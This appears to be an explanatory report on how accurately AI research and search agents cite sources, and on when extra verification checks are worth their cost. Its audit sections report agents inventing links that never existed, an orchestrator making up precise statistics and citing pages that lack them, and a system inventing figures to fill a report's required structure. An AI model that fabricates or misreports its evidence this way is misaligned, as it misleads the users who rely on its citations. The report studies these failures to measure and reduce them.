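| OpenAI | 78.0% | 41 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 31 | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Google Gemini | 81.4% | 111 | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| Grok | 83.6% | 8 | – | – |
| You.com | – | – | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Microsoft Copilot | – | – | 62.1% | 90.2% |

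The audits' results agree for OpenAI but differ by more than 30 percentage points for Perplexity and Gemini. The audits used different questions, judges and product versions, so a score from one can't serve as a baseline for the other. For example, more than half of the questions in the August audit were about public controversies.

Some of the August figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, and three or four of the citations were accurate. But the judge classed only about seven of the statements as relevant to the question, and found support for almost none of those. Nearly all the accurate citations would then have to belong to statements classed as irrelevant. Four of OpenAI's eight scores are also exactly 87.5% or 12.5%, which is an odd coincidence.

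In 2026, *Cited but Not Verified* tested 14 models on 130 research questions, some of them from *DeepResearch Bench*. It checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right subject, and whether it supported the specific claim.

| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
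| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Every model scored lowest on supported claims. Newer models weren't necessarily better, since GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Claude Opus 4.5.

The scoring was strict. A claim failed if the page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. The audit also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Writers often cite this way, but the rule penalizes an agent that puts its own comment between two facts from a page.

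*Verified Misguidance* used a much larger sample, although it examined ordinary answers from models with web search instead of long research reports. It tested ten models from five companies on 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask one another for expert advice. Of the 761,495 checkable citations, 30.6% misrepresented the cited page, with rates ranging from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. In most of these cases, the page didn't contain the claim at all.

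Even a low failure rate affects many answers when each answer has many citations. Anthropic's Sonnet model misrepresented the source in 13.1% of its citations, but 62.9% of its answers contained at least one such citation. If citations failed independently, about 83% of answers would have contained one, given the average of 12.7 citations per answer. The lower observed share suggests that bad citations cluster in certain answers, though variation in the number of citations per answer also lowers it.

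The newest models in these audits of citation support are from early 2026, and their developers have since released others, so current agents may do better.

### Links to pages that may never have existed

Broken links are easier to detect than unsupported claims. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked about 23,000 links in ten systems' answers to the *DeepResearch Bench* tasks. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links didn't work. They classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. By that test, the systems had invented 3% to 13% of their links.

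The archive doesn't save every page, so some of these links may once have worked. But Rao and colleagues excluded pages that blocked their software and argue that their estimates are conservative overall.

The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the two agents' links, invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary search models, so the combined rate doesn't show that deep research agents in general invent more links.

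Agents can correct most of these errors themselves. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for checking links and let them revise their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links it had already rejected.

### More searching, less accurate citations

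An agent usually has to search more to corroborate a claim, and the extra searching can make its citations less accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls and measured the share of claims that the cited pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
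| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average drop was 42 percentage points. More than 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages at every limit, so the agents still found suitable pages but reported their contents less accurately. An agent that combines many pages may be more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one. The scoring rule for uncited sentences may also have contributed, if more research led to longer passages with one citation at the end. The experiment covered only two models, and the results come without margins of error.

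*Verified Misguidance*, by contrast, found that cited pages did not support 33.7% of citations in answers with one to five citations, but only 28.2% in answers with 20 or more. That comparison mixes models with different habits, so the experiment that changed the limit for a single model is better evidence about the effect of searching. Still, citing more pages doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Anthropic's Sonnet cited about twice as many pages per answer as its smaller Haiku model, with almost the same failure rate.

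Reports with a lower percentage of supported citations can also contain more supported citations in total. In the audit by Du and colleagues, Gemini's reports had about 111 supported citations and 25 unsupported ones, while Perplexity's had about 31 and 3. Gemini gave the reader more evidence, but also about eight times as many unsupported citations to find.

### Where the support gets lost

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher collects extracts from web pages, a researcher turns them into notes, and an orchestrator directs the others and writes the final report. Claims can change or lose their citations at each handover.

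Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced these losses in three open-source systems on 20 tasks. They compared each agent's sentences with what that agent had received, to avoid blaming it for mistakes it had inherited. They distinguished four kinds of mistake. An agent could write something its material didn't support, rely on material that had no citation, leave out the citation, or give only some of the citations a sentence needed.

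| System | Mistakes when extracting from or summarizing one page | Researcher's mistakes | Orchestrator's mistakes | Supported sentences in the final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 3.8% | 70.8% | 30.9% | 58.7% |
| MS-Agent | 0.9% | 46.6% | 16.8% | 28.5% |
| TrajectoryKit | 14.9% | 50.0% | 92.5% | 7.1% |

The last column is citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation whose citations support them. A sentence with no citation counts as a failure, so an agent can't improve its score by citing only its safest claims.

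Agents were fairly reliable when they handled one page at a time. AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in 3.8% of the extracts it took from single pages, but in 62.0% of the sentences it wrote to summarize several pages. An agent also has to combine pages when it compares sources for corroboration.

The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. The researcher made mistakes more often, but much of what it wrote never reached the final report. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, so the information itself may often have been correct. For example, if the orchestrator copied the machinery maker's revenue from the researcher's notes but left out the link to the release, the figure would still be correct, but the reader couldn't check it. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which readers can't open.

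TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, had a more serious problem. Unsupported content accounted for 95% of the errors in its final reports, often because the orchestrator made up a precise statistic and cited a page that didn't contain it. Yet its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a general test of quality, so a high quality score isn't evidence that the citations are sound.

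Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One replaced the researcher's notes with the original extracts, and the other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70%, but the standard errors were between three and four points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, also found large differences between systems. They examined two open-source systems on 100 tasks, using GPT-5 to classify errors in the records of each run. In 25 tasks, one system filled gaps with claims its evidence didn't support, and the other did so in 80. The second system seems to have invented missing information to complete a report's required structure. For example, a user who asks for revenue figures for ten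 companies may get ten figures even if the agent found only eight.

### Which sites the agents cite

*Verified Misguidance* found that blogs and social media accounted for 29.2% of cited pages, company websites for 21.1%, official institutions for 17.5%, and research publications for 8.8%.

Models from the same company cited similar types of site. The audit also judged whether each type of source suited the question. A personal blog, for example, might be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. Differences between companies explained 96% of the variation in how often models chose unsuitable sources. *Verified Misguidance* attributes this mainly to the search systems that a company's models share. That is plausible, but a company's models may also have similar training, and the audit included only two per company. If the explanation is right, asking a second model from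 the same company is a poor way to find different kinds of source, as is using a second search tool with the same index.

Choosing suitable sources and reporting them accurately were separate skills. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable types of source, but 42.3% misrepresented the page. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. In one case, all ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, so comparing their answers alone would not have shown how much their support differed. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and all their citations supported what they wrote. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations did not support what they wrote.

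In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) rated 3,996 pages that 12 search and AI systems returned for 100 questions. They scored eight qualities, including accuracy, neutrality, freshness and the authority of the site. GPT-5's sources scored 89 out of 100 overall, while the other systems' sources scored between 78 and 83. One of the researchers works for GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

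GPT-5 also had the smallest share of sources that appeared in the first five pages of Google's results. The share was 55% for Tavily, the search tool with the lowest score. Jin and colleagues conclude that AI search can find good pages that a simple keyword search misses.

Citing a variety of sites doesn't guarantee a variety of views. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked leading questions about public debates, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. They called an answer one-sided if it lacked arguments for the question's premise or arguments against it. Between 55% and 95% of the deep research products' answers were one-sided. An agent that searches only for reasons to support a premise may find many sites that agree, partly because its queries left out sites that disagree.

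### Different sources on every run

In the newest study of repeated runs, *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (Sharma and Suchdev, 2026), GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each compared Microsoft and Alphabet 18 times. The prompts differed by at most one sentence, which asked for special attention to growth or to resilience. That sentence had no detectable effect on which sources the reports cited.

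| Measure | OpenAI agent | Anthropic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sources cited per report | 7 | 35 |
| Different sources across 18 reports | 21 | 391 |
| Average overlap between two reports | 44% | 5% |

The OpenAI agent kept returning to the same material, with 94% of its citations going to nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings. The Anthropic agent usually found a new set of pages, and it wrote its reports from search results without opening the pages. Its 5% overlap is still higher than the roughly 1% that Pykälä and Kaski found for Google's agent using the same measure.

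Such a low overlap doesn't mean that the runs gathered independent evidence, because different pages about Microsoft's revenue can all repeat the same filing.

### Evidence met early or often

The order in which an agent finds its sources can also affect its report. Sharma and Suchdev cite a benchmark, DeepHalluBench, on which the tested agents favoured evidence they saw early or repeatedly. This would give extra weight to widely copied stories. If a dozen outlets reprint the agency's $412 million, the agent will probably see that figure earlier and more often than the release's $421 million.

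Yu and colleagues looked for agents that ignored contradictions or relied too heavily on early or prominent sources. They found at least one of these faults in 10 of 100 tasks for one system and 23 for the other. Because they counted both faults in a single category, the figures don't show how often the order of sources alone affected a report.

### How far to trust the automatic judges

These audits are too large to do by hand, so language models make most of the judgements. The researchers checked these against human judgements in different ways.

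*Verified Misguidance* provides the strongest evidence. Three people labelled 200 samples for each kind of judgement, and the model's agreement with their majority view had a Cohen's kappa between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Hirsch and colleagues had people label 50 sentences from AI-Q. Their automatic method matched the human labels on 76% of them, with a kappa of 0.62. Two people working separately agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71, so some of the cases were difficult for people too.

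*DeepTRACE* compared a model's judgements of whether a source supported a statement with 100 judgements made by people, and found a correlation of 0.62. If half the statements were supported and the model erred equally in both directions, it would have disagreed with people about 19% of the time. That would be higher than the 12.5% unsupported rate for OpenAI's product.

The other audits provide less evidence about their judges. *Cited but Not Verified* adjusted its judge after people reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions, but gives no agreement rate. Du and colleagues compared their automatic report-quality scores with experts' scores, but that comparison doesn't cover their separate test of citation support. The *SourceBench* judge differed from people by an average of 0.4 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale, depending on the quality it was rating. Jin and colleagues measured this difference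 on the same 45 pages they had used to refine the judge, so its errors on new pages could be larger.

A judge's errors don't necessarily spoil a comparison between systems. Suppose it wrongly rejects a share a of the supported citations and wrongly accepts a share b of the unsupported ones. If the true share of supported citations is s, the measured share is

s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b.

With a at 10% and b at 20%, a system with 90% true support would score 83%, and one with 60% would score 62%. The measured gap is smaller than the real one, but the better system still ranks first.

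This holds only if the judge makes the same errors on every system. Kim and colleagues found that models most overrated other models from their own company. That is a concern here because GPT-5 judged OpenAI's product in *DeepTRACE* and ranked it first. But the audits show no consistent sign of favouritism. In *DeepResearch Bench*, a Google model ranked Google's agent third of four for citation support, and the OpenAI judge in *Verified Misguidance* found that GPT-5 misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations.

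Audits can score only the citations whose pages they can read, however accurate the judge is. *Verified Misguidance* retrieved only 58.3% of the distinct pages that its models cited, and failed to retrieve forum pages especially often. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded about 15% of pages for similar reasons. The excluded citations may be better or worse than the scored ones.

### Counting sites instead of origins

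None of these audits traced the cited pages to their evidence roots. A test of citation support compares a sentence with a page, so it gives the same result whether the page is original reporting or a reprint. *SourceBench* also rates each page separately, so a respected newspaper's copy of an agency story could score highly on all eight quality measures. Zhao and colleagues did group citations by root, and they found false corroboration in a third of the answers they audited.

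An audit could add this measure by counting the evidence roots behind each of a report's main claims. A total for the whole report would be less useful, because a report might draw on ten roots for ten different claims and still have only one behind the revenue figure.

Counting sites can make the less well-supported report look better. The Anthropic agent had 35 sources and the OpenAI agent had seven, but Sharma and Suchdev didn't check where the information on those pages came from. The 35 pages may trace back to fewer original sources than the seven documents.

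## When is an extra check worth its cost?

An agent that doubts a claim can act on it anyway, decline to act, or check it first. The right choice depends on both how doubtful the claim is and what the agent is about to do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of an agent that stored a customer's address sixty days ago. If the agent is about to post routine printed documents, a mistake would cause less trouble than a check, so it should send them without checking. If it is about to ship something valuable, it should confirm the address first, and shouldn't ship if it can't.

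### When a check can change the decision

A check is useful only if at least one possible result would change the agent's decision. Its value of information is the expected loss it avoids, before subtracting the check's cost.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the $412 million revenue figure is wrong. The lender loses 1 unit if the agent leaves the spreadsheet cell empty and 10 if it enters a wrong figure. Entering the figure unchecked has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent should leave the cell empty and accept a loss of 1.

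Now suppose a check gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whether the figure is right or wrong. It confirms the figure 74% of the time (72% when the figure is right and 2% when it is wrong). After a confirmation, the chance of error is 0.02/0.74, or 2.7%, so the agent can enter the figure with an expected loss of 0.27. After a refutation, the chance of error is 69%, and the agent should leave the cell empty. The expected loss with the check is 0.74 × 0.27 + 0.26 × 1 = 0.46. The check reduces the expected loss by 0.54, so it is worth making if it costs less than that.

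In general, let p be the chance that the claim is false, L the loss from acting on a false claim, and a the cost of abstaining. Let q be the chance that the check confirms the claim, and p₁ and p₂ the chances that the claim is false after a confirmation and a refutation. Then

value = min(pL, a) − [q × min(p₁L, a) + (1 − q) × min(p₂L, a)],

where min means the smaller of the two numbers.

The average of p₁ and p₂, weighted by how often each result occurs, is p. So if the agent would act whatever the check showed, the part in square brackets is just pL, and the check is worth nothing. The check is also worth nothing if the agent would abstain either way. Wang and colleagues point out that a planner will never make a check if it values checks by how much they reduce the risk of an action it has already chosen, because on average they don't reduce that risk.

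The table shows how the value of the same check changes with the loss from entering a wrong figure.

| Loss from a wrong figure | Best choice without a check | Value of one check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enter the figure | 0 |
| 3 | Enter the figure | 0.28 |
| 5 | Either | 0.64 |
| 10 | Leave the cell empty | 0.54 |
| 30 | Leave the cell empty | 0.14 |
| 100 | Leave the cell empty | 0 |

If the check costs 0.1, the agent should enter the figure unchecked when a mistake would cost less than 2, check when it would cost between 2 and 32, and leave the cell empty when it would cost more. When a mistake would cost 100, for example, a single check is pointless because even a confirmed figure is too risky to enter. A more accurate check, right 97% of the time, would save 0.18 at that level, and a perfect one would save 0.8 however high the stakes.

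Wang and colleagues built software that applies this reasoning before an agent acts on stored information. They made some of the stored facts out of date and tested the software in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents send messages and change phone settings. When they varied only the loss from a mistake, the software checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. In the high-loss cases it allowed no harmful actions, while a version that did not account for the size of the loss allowed them 64.2% of the time.

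In the main test, the software again allowed harmful actions in 0% of cases, compared with 66.7% for an agent that always went ahead and 23.7% for a policy that ran every available check without weighing the remaining risk. The software also spent 33.9% less on checks than a policy that chose all its checks in advance. But the agent using the software acted in only 44.2% of cases, and the software had information about each check's reliability that a real agent often lacks.

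The results were weaker in AppWorld, a second simulated environment. The software spent 21.3% less on checks than the policy that planned them in advance, but it completed fewer tasks (28.0% compared with 30.5%) and allowed harmful actions in 7.9% of cases.

### When to stop checking

In the revenue case, suppose the first check confirms the figure, leaving a 2.7% chance of error. A second, independent check has a 12% chance of refuting the figure, which would bring the chance of error back to 20%. The agent would then leave the cell empty, taking a loss of 1 instead of an expected loss of 2. The second check therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.12.

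If the second check is a copy of the first, such as another page that takes its figure from the same news agency, it will always confirm the first and saves nothing. If it has a 50% chance of being a copy, it saves 0.06.

After two independent confirmations, the chance that the figure is wrong is 0.3%. If a third check contradicted it, that chance would rise only to 2.7% and the agent would still enter the figure, so a third check on its own has no value.

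The statistician Abraham Wald developed a general method for deciding when to stop making observations and published it in 1945 in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After each observation, the tester updates a likelihood ratio, the factor by which the results so far multiply the odds that the claim is true. The tester accepts the claim if the ratio reaches an upper limit, rejects it if the ratio falls to a lower limit, and otherwise makes another observation, so the number of observations isn't fixed in advance.

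The limits on the likelihood ratio depend on how many errors the tester will tolerate. To accept at most about 2% of false claims and reject at most about 2% of true ones, the tester accepts a claim when the ratio reaches 0.98/0.02 = 49 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/49. Each confirmation from a check that is right 90% of the time multiplies the ratio by 9, and each refutation divides it by 9. Two confirmations raise the ratio from 1 to 81, which is enough to accept. If the first two results conflict, the ratio returns to 1 and the tester continues. The tester therefore stops when confirmations outnumber refutations by two, or the reverse.

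Wald's method takes 2.4 checks on average and gives the wrong verdict 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a majority of three checks and 0.9% for a majority of five. Unlike rerunning a software test until it passes, the method counts every result, so stopping early doesn't bias it.

Wald's limits can also be set from losses instead of chosen error rates. If each check in the revenue case adds 0.1 to the loss, the best policy happens to be the same one, stopping when one side leads by two. That policy's expected loss, including the checks, is 0.48, compared with 0.56 for exactly one check and 1 for none.

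All of this assumes that the checks err independently. If every check after the first copies the first, the agent always stops after two matching results and is wrong 10% of the time instead of 1.2%.

### Checks that help only in combination

An agent that considers only the next check can stop too early. Suppose the first check in the revenue case refutes the figure. One confirmation would bring the chance of error from 69% back to 20%, which is still too high to enter the figure, so one more check alone couldn't change the decision. Two confirmations would bring it down to 2.7%, which is low enough to enter it. Planning for up to two more checks saves 0.19 before subtracting their cost, and the agent would run only 1.35 checks on average, because it can stop if the next one also refutes the figure.

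The mistake is more serious when a wrong figure would cause a loss of 100. One confirmation isn't enough to justify entering the figure, so an agent that looks only one check ahead never starts. But two independent checks have a 65% chance of both confirming the figure, which would reduce the expected loss from entering it to 0.31. The pair saves 0.45 on average, even though either check alone would save nothing. Since the agent can stop if the first check refutes the figure, the plan is worthwhile if each check costs less than about 0.26.

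Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they tuned their software. When it looked only one check ahead, it allowed 17% of the safe actions. When it also considered pairs of checks whenever no single check seemed worthwhile, it allowed all of them. It allowed no harmful actions in either case. Average spending on checks rose from 0.06 to 1.21.

Planning more than one check ahead can also save money. On 2,000 harder cases, a planner that considered every possible sequence of checks spent 2.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for one that looked a single step ahead, and its overall losses were lower. But the number of sequences grows quickly with the number of checks, so the full calculation is practical only for small problems.

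*ActiveEvidence* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that choose which images to examine before answering a question. It defines the interaction between two pieces of evidence as the value of having both, minus the value of each alone. In the revenue case with a loss of 100, two independent checks have an interaction of 0.45 − 0 − 0 = 0.45. With a loss of 10, a check and its copy have an interaction of 0.54 − 0.54 − 0.54 = −0.54, because the copy adds nothing.

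Their software estimates the value of each image and sets upper and lower limits on the interactions. It then calculates exact interactions only where they could change which action looks best, either examining another image or stopping. It ends the calculation once no alternative could beat the current choice by more than a set tolerance. On average, the software calculated about 20 interactions per decision instead of 191, and it made the same choice as the full calculation 99.2% of the time.

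| Method | Answer score (maximum 1) | Images requested | Time within which 95% of cases finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.687 | 0 | 0.22 seconds |
| Always request images | 0.817 | 4.93 | 1.69 seconds |
| Choose by value, one step ahead | 0.811 | 2.13 | 0.82 seconds |
| *ActiveEvidence* | 0.842 | 1.74 | 0.74 seconds |

Always requesting images found more of the relevant evidence (95% compared with 87%) but led to worse answers. The test had only 128 cases, and the strongest alternative, a different trained method, scored 0.828. Hu and colleagues also note that their guarantee covers only the software's own estimates. If the software wrongly treats two copies as independent evidence, it can correctly calculate that the second copy is worth requesting. Preparing the training data took so many resources that the method yields a net saving only after 580 to 1,290 questions.

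### What a check costs

The most obvious cost is money, for the text the model reads and writes and for any fees a search company or database charges. Models are usually billed by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word, and an agent normally processes its whole history again at each step. If an agent opens a 3,000-token page with 25 steps left, the page adds 75,000 tokens of reading, although many providers charge less for text the model has already processed.

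Checks also take time. An agent can run several at once to reduce the delay, but then it can't stop after the first two agree. Running five checks together takes about as long as running one, but Wald's rule needs only 2.4 checks on average. Temporary faults often require waiting before a retry, which adds delay even if the call itself is free.

Many services also limit how many calls a user can make per minute or per day. Under such a limit, making one check means giving up another. If a report has fifty claims and the agent has twenty calls left, it should use them on the claims where a check would help most, even if all fifty would be worth checking without the limit.

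Extra results can make an agent's work worse as well as slower. They may obscure the relevant facts, and *Cited but Not Verified* found that citations became less accurate as agents searched more.

An extra check can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ToolGate*, using an agent that answered questions about images with tools for tasks such as reading text and finding objects. They asked the agent for its best answer just before and just after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call changed a wrong answer to a right one in 11.8% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 9.9%. The other 78.3% of calls didn't immediately change whether the answer was right, though some may have helped later.

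In a smaller sample, the tool was wrong and the agent had been right in 309 cases. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). This is a rough estimate because another model judged which tool results were wrong, and two rounds of its judgements differed on 35% of the cases.

In a controlled test, Liu and colleagues told the agent that a detector had found no sign of an object that was clearly in the picture. On average, the agent gave a 14% probability that the object was visible, compared with 99% when the detector's report was correct. Telling the agent to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised the average only to 46%. If an agent can't reliably ignore a bad result, the safest way to avoid being misled is to skip tool calls that are unlikely to help.

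### Choosing which steps to check

A coding agent may take dozens of steps to fix one fault, and any of them could be a mistake. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent does better if a model compares several possible actions before each step. Without checks, an agent based on MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.5% of 500 software repair tasks. In preliminary single runs, checking every step raised this to 76.0% or 76.2%, depending on how many options the agent proposed, and cost 2.2 to 2.3 times as much.

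They then trained a small model to score each action the agent proposes. If the score is high enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives, and the small model chooses the best one. The table shows the results of the main experiment.

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost compared with no checks | Steps checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.5% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Agent's own model checks every step | 75.3% | 3.35 | 100% |
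| Untrained small model checks every step | 76.4% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Trained small model checks selected steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 3.4% |

The 1.7-point gain from selective checking could be partly due to chance, since the score without checks had a reported spread of 1.4 points either way. Zou and colleagues also chose the score that triggers a check using 202 of the same 500 tasks, which may make the result look better than it is, and treated the small model as free to run. But selective checking also raised the success rate of a second agent, based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. Checking every step with that agent's own model cost four times as much as no checking and raised the success rate by less than 0.1 points.

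Which steps were checked mattered more than how many. In the preliminary runs, checking every fifth step gave a success rate of 75.0%, while checking only the closing steps, about 4% of the total, gave 76.6%. Checking can also distract an agent. When the researchers told the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it to vary them, its success rate fell to about 70%.

Liu and colleagues used an even simpler method to reduce the number of tool calls. Before each call, a small statistical model takes a summary of the agent's work so far and the proposed call. It estimates the probability that the call is worth making and blocks it if that probability is below 50%. They trained the model to identify calls that had changed a wrong answer to a right one in runs that ended correctly.

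This cut the agent's token use to 64–69% of the original. When the statistical model had no training examples from the test sets, accuracy rose only slightly, from 70.8% to 71.2% for one agent and from 75.2% to 75.3% for another. With training examples from those sets, the first agent's accuracy rose to 72.5%.

*RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed et al., 2026) applies a value-of-information rule to eye screening. One model diagnoses diseases from a photograph of the retina, and the system either accepts the diagnosis or refers the case to a doctor. Before deciding, it can consult a second model or a tool that examines which parts of the photograph influenced the models. It does so only if the expected benefit exceeds the tool's measured delay, converted into units of risk. The researchers set the conversion rate as high as they could while still catching nearly as many errors as using every tool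 on every case would.

The rule cut computing time by 29%, from 345 to 246 milliseconds per photograph, without detectably reducing the number of errors it caught. Most of that saving came from never using the 81-millisecond tool that examined the photograph. A developer who knew this tool was unhelpful could have switched it off and saved almost as much time without any rule.

With a weaker main model, the system consulted the second model in 24.8% of cases, and the second model's disagreement helped to identify errors. With a stronger main model, the system consulted the second model in only 7.7% of cases, and disagreement added almost nothing to what the main model's own uncertainty already showed. The stronger main model made an unsafe decision in 229 of the 640 test cases, and the second model was also unsafe in 160 of those.

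### Price, delay or dependence

The cost of running a model is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a set of difficult science questions cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 a question less than 18 months later.

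The rate at which model prices fall varies by task and over time. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives an average decline of about 47% per quarter across five benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year for two sets of mathematics problems. According to Roodman and Bye, prices fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. These estimates cover models answering benchmark questions, and don't show that searches, databases or human reviewers are getting cheaper.

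In the revenue case, cheaper models could make a second check worthwhile. Suppose the check costs 0.10 in model fees and 0.05 in delay. After one confirmation, an independent check saves 0.12, which is less than its total cost of 0.15. If fees fall 13-fold in a year, the total drops to about 0.06, and the check becomes worth making. Delay would then make up most of the cost, so further price cuts would make little difference.

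If there is a 90% chance that the second check is a copy of the first, it saves only 0.012. The agent shouldn't make it even if the fee drops to zero, because the loss from the delay alone is greater than that. Even with no fee and no delay, the effective number of reports limits how much more checks can add.

Price matters most when an agent has access to independent evidence that is expensive to process, such as a long filing that nobody has summarised. When a customer is waiting for an answer, delay soon limits how many checks are worth running. Delay hardly matters in an overnight research task, where the limit is likely to be that further sources aren't independent of those already checked.

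### Can agents judge their own uncertainty?

These rules require an estimate of how likely a claim is to be wrong, so an overconfident agent will skip checks it should make. In the revenue case, suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance of error when the chance is really 20%. It calculates that even if a check refuted the figure, the chance of error would rise only to 8%, which is too low to stop it from entering the figure. It therefore enters the figure without checking, and its expected loss is 2 rather than the 0.1 it calculated.

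Wang and colleagues first gave their software uncorrected confidence scores for stored facts, which came partly from a language model. The software made no checks and approved 99.2% of actions, and 65.8% of all cases ended in a harmful action. They then calibrated the scores by adjusting them to match how often similar facts had turned out to be wrong. This reduced the average gap between predicted and actual error rates from 32 to 8 percentage points. With the calibrated scores, the software approved 33.3% of actions and allowed no harmful ones.

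Calibration requires a record of past cases with known outcomes. When calibrated on only a tenth of the data, the software allowed harmful actions in 3.4% of cases and blocked 14% of the safe ones. It also can't assess a risk it hasn't identified. In tests with unfamiliar tools and differently worded requests, it sometimes failed to identify which facts an action depended on, and harmful actions occurred again in 8% to 15% of cases.

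Asking an agent to judge whether a check is worthwhile can increase its tool use and lower its accuracy. When Liu and colleagues told their agent to judge the value of each tool call, its calls rose from 2.7 to 5.9 per question and its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 60.0%. Telling it to use tools sparingly had little effect on either. The agent ran on a model with 30 billion parameters, and stronger models may judge better.

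Estimates that work well on familiar cases can also fail on unfamiliar ones. Sulman and colleagues trained their system to predict when a diagnosis was unsafe. When they severely blurred the photographs, the share of unsafe diagnoses rose from 36% to 72%, but the average predicted risk fell from 36% to 13%. A simple measure of image quality, taken before the diagnosis, caught most of the blurred photographs. On photographs from a different population, the system referred 87% of cases to a doctor and still made more unsafe decisions than its target allowed.

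A developer can avoid relying on an agent's self-assessment by recording how often each tool has improved or worsened an answer. Liu and colleagues found that a version of their statistical model whose only input was the agent's choice of tool achieved 72.1% accuracy with 75% of the original tokens. The full version, which also used the agent's work so far as input, did only slightly better, with 72.5% accuracy and 67% of the tokens.

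For actions with serious consequences, the developer can require a check however confident the agent is, and have software block the action if the check fails. Suppose an agent says there is a 1% chance of error in each of a hundred revenue figures, and a check costs 0.1. The requirement adds 0.12 to the expected loss for each figure where the agent is right about the risk, mostly from the cost of the check. It cuts the expected loss from 2 to 0.56 for each figure where the real chance of error is 20%. The requirement therefore lowers the total expected loss if the agent is this overconfident about at least eight of the hundred figures.
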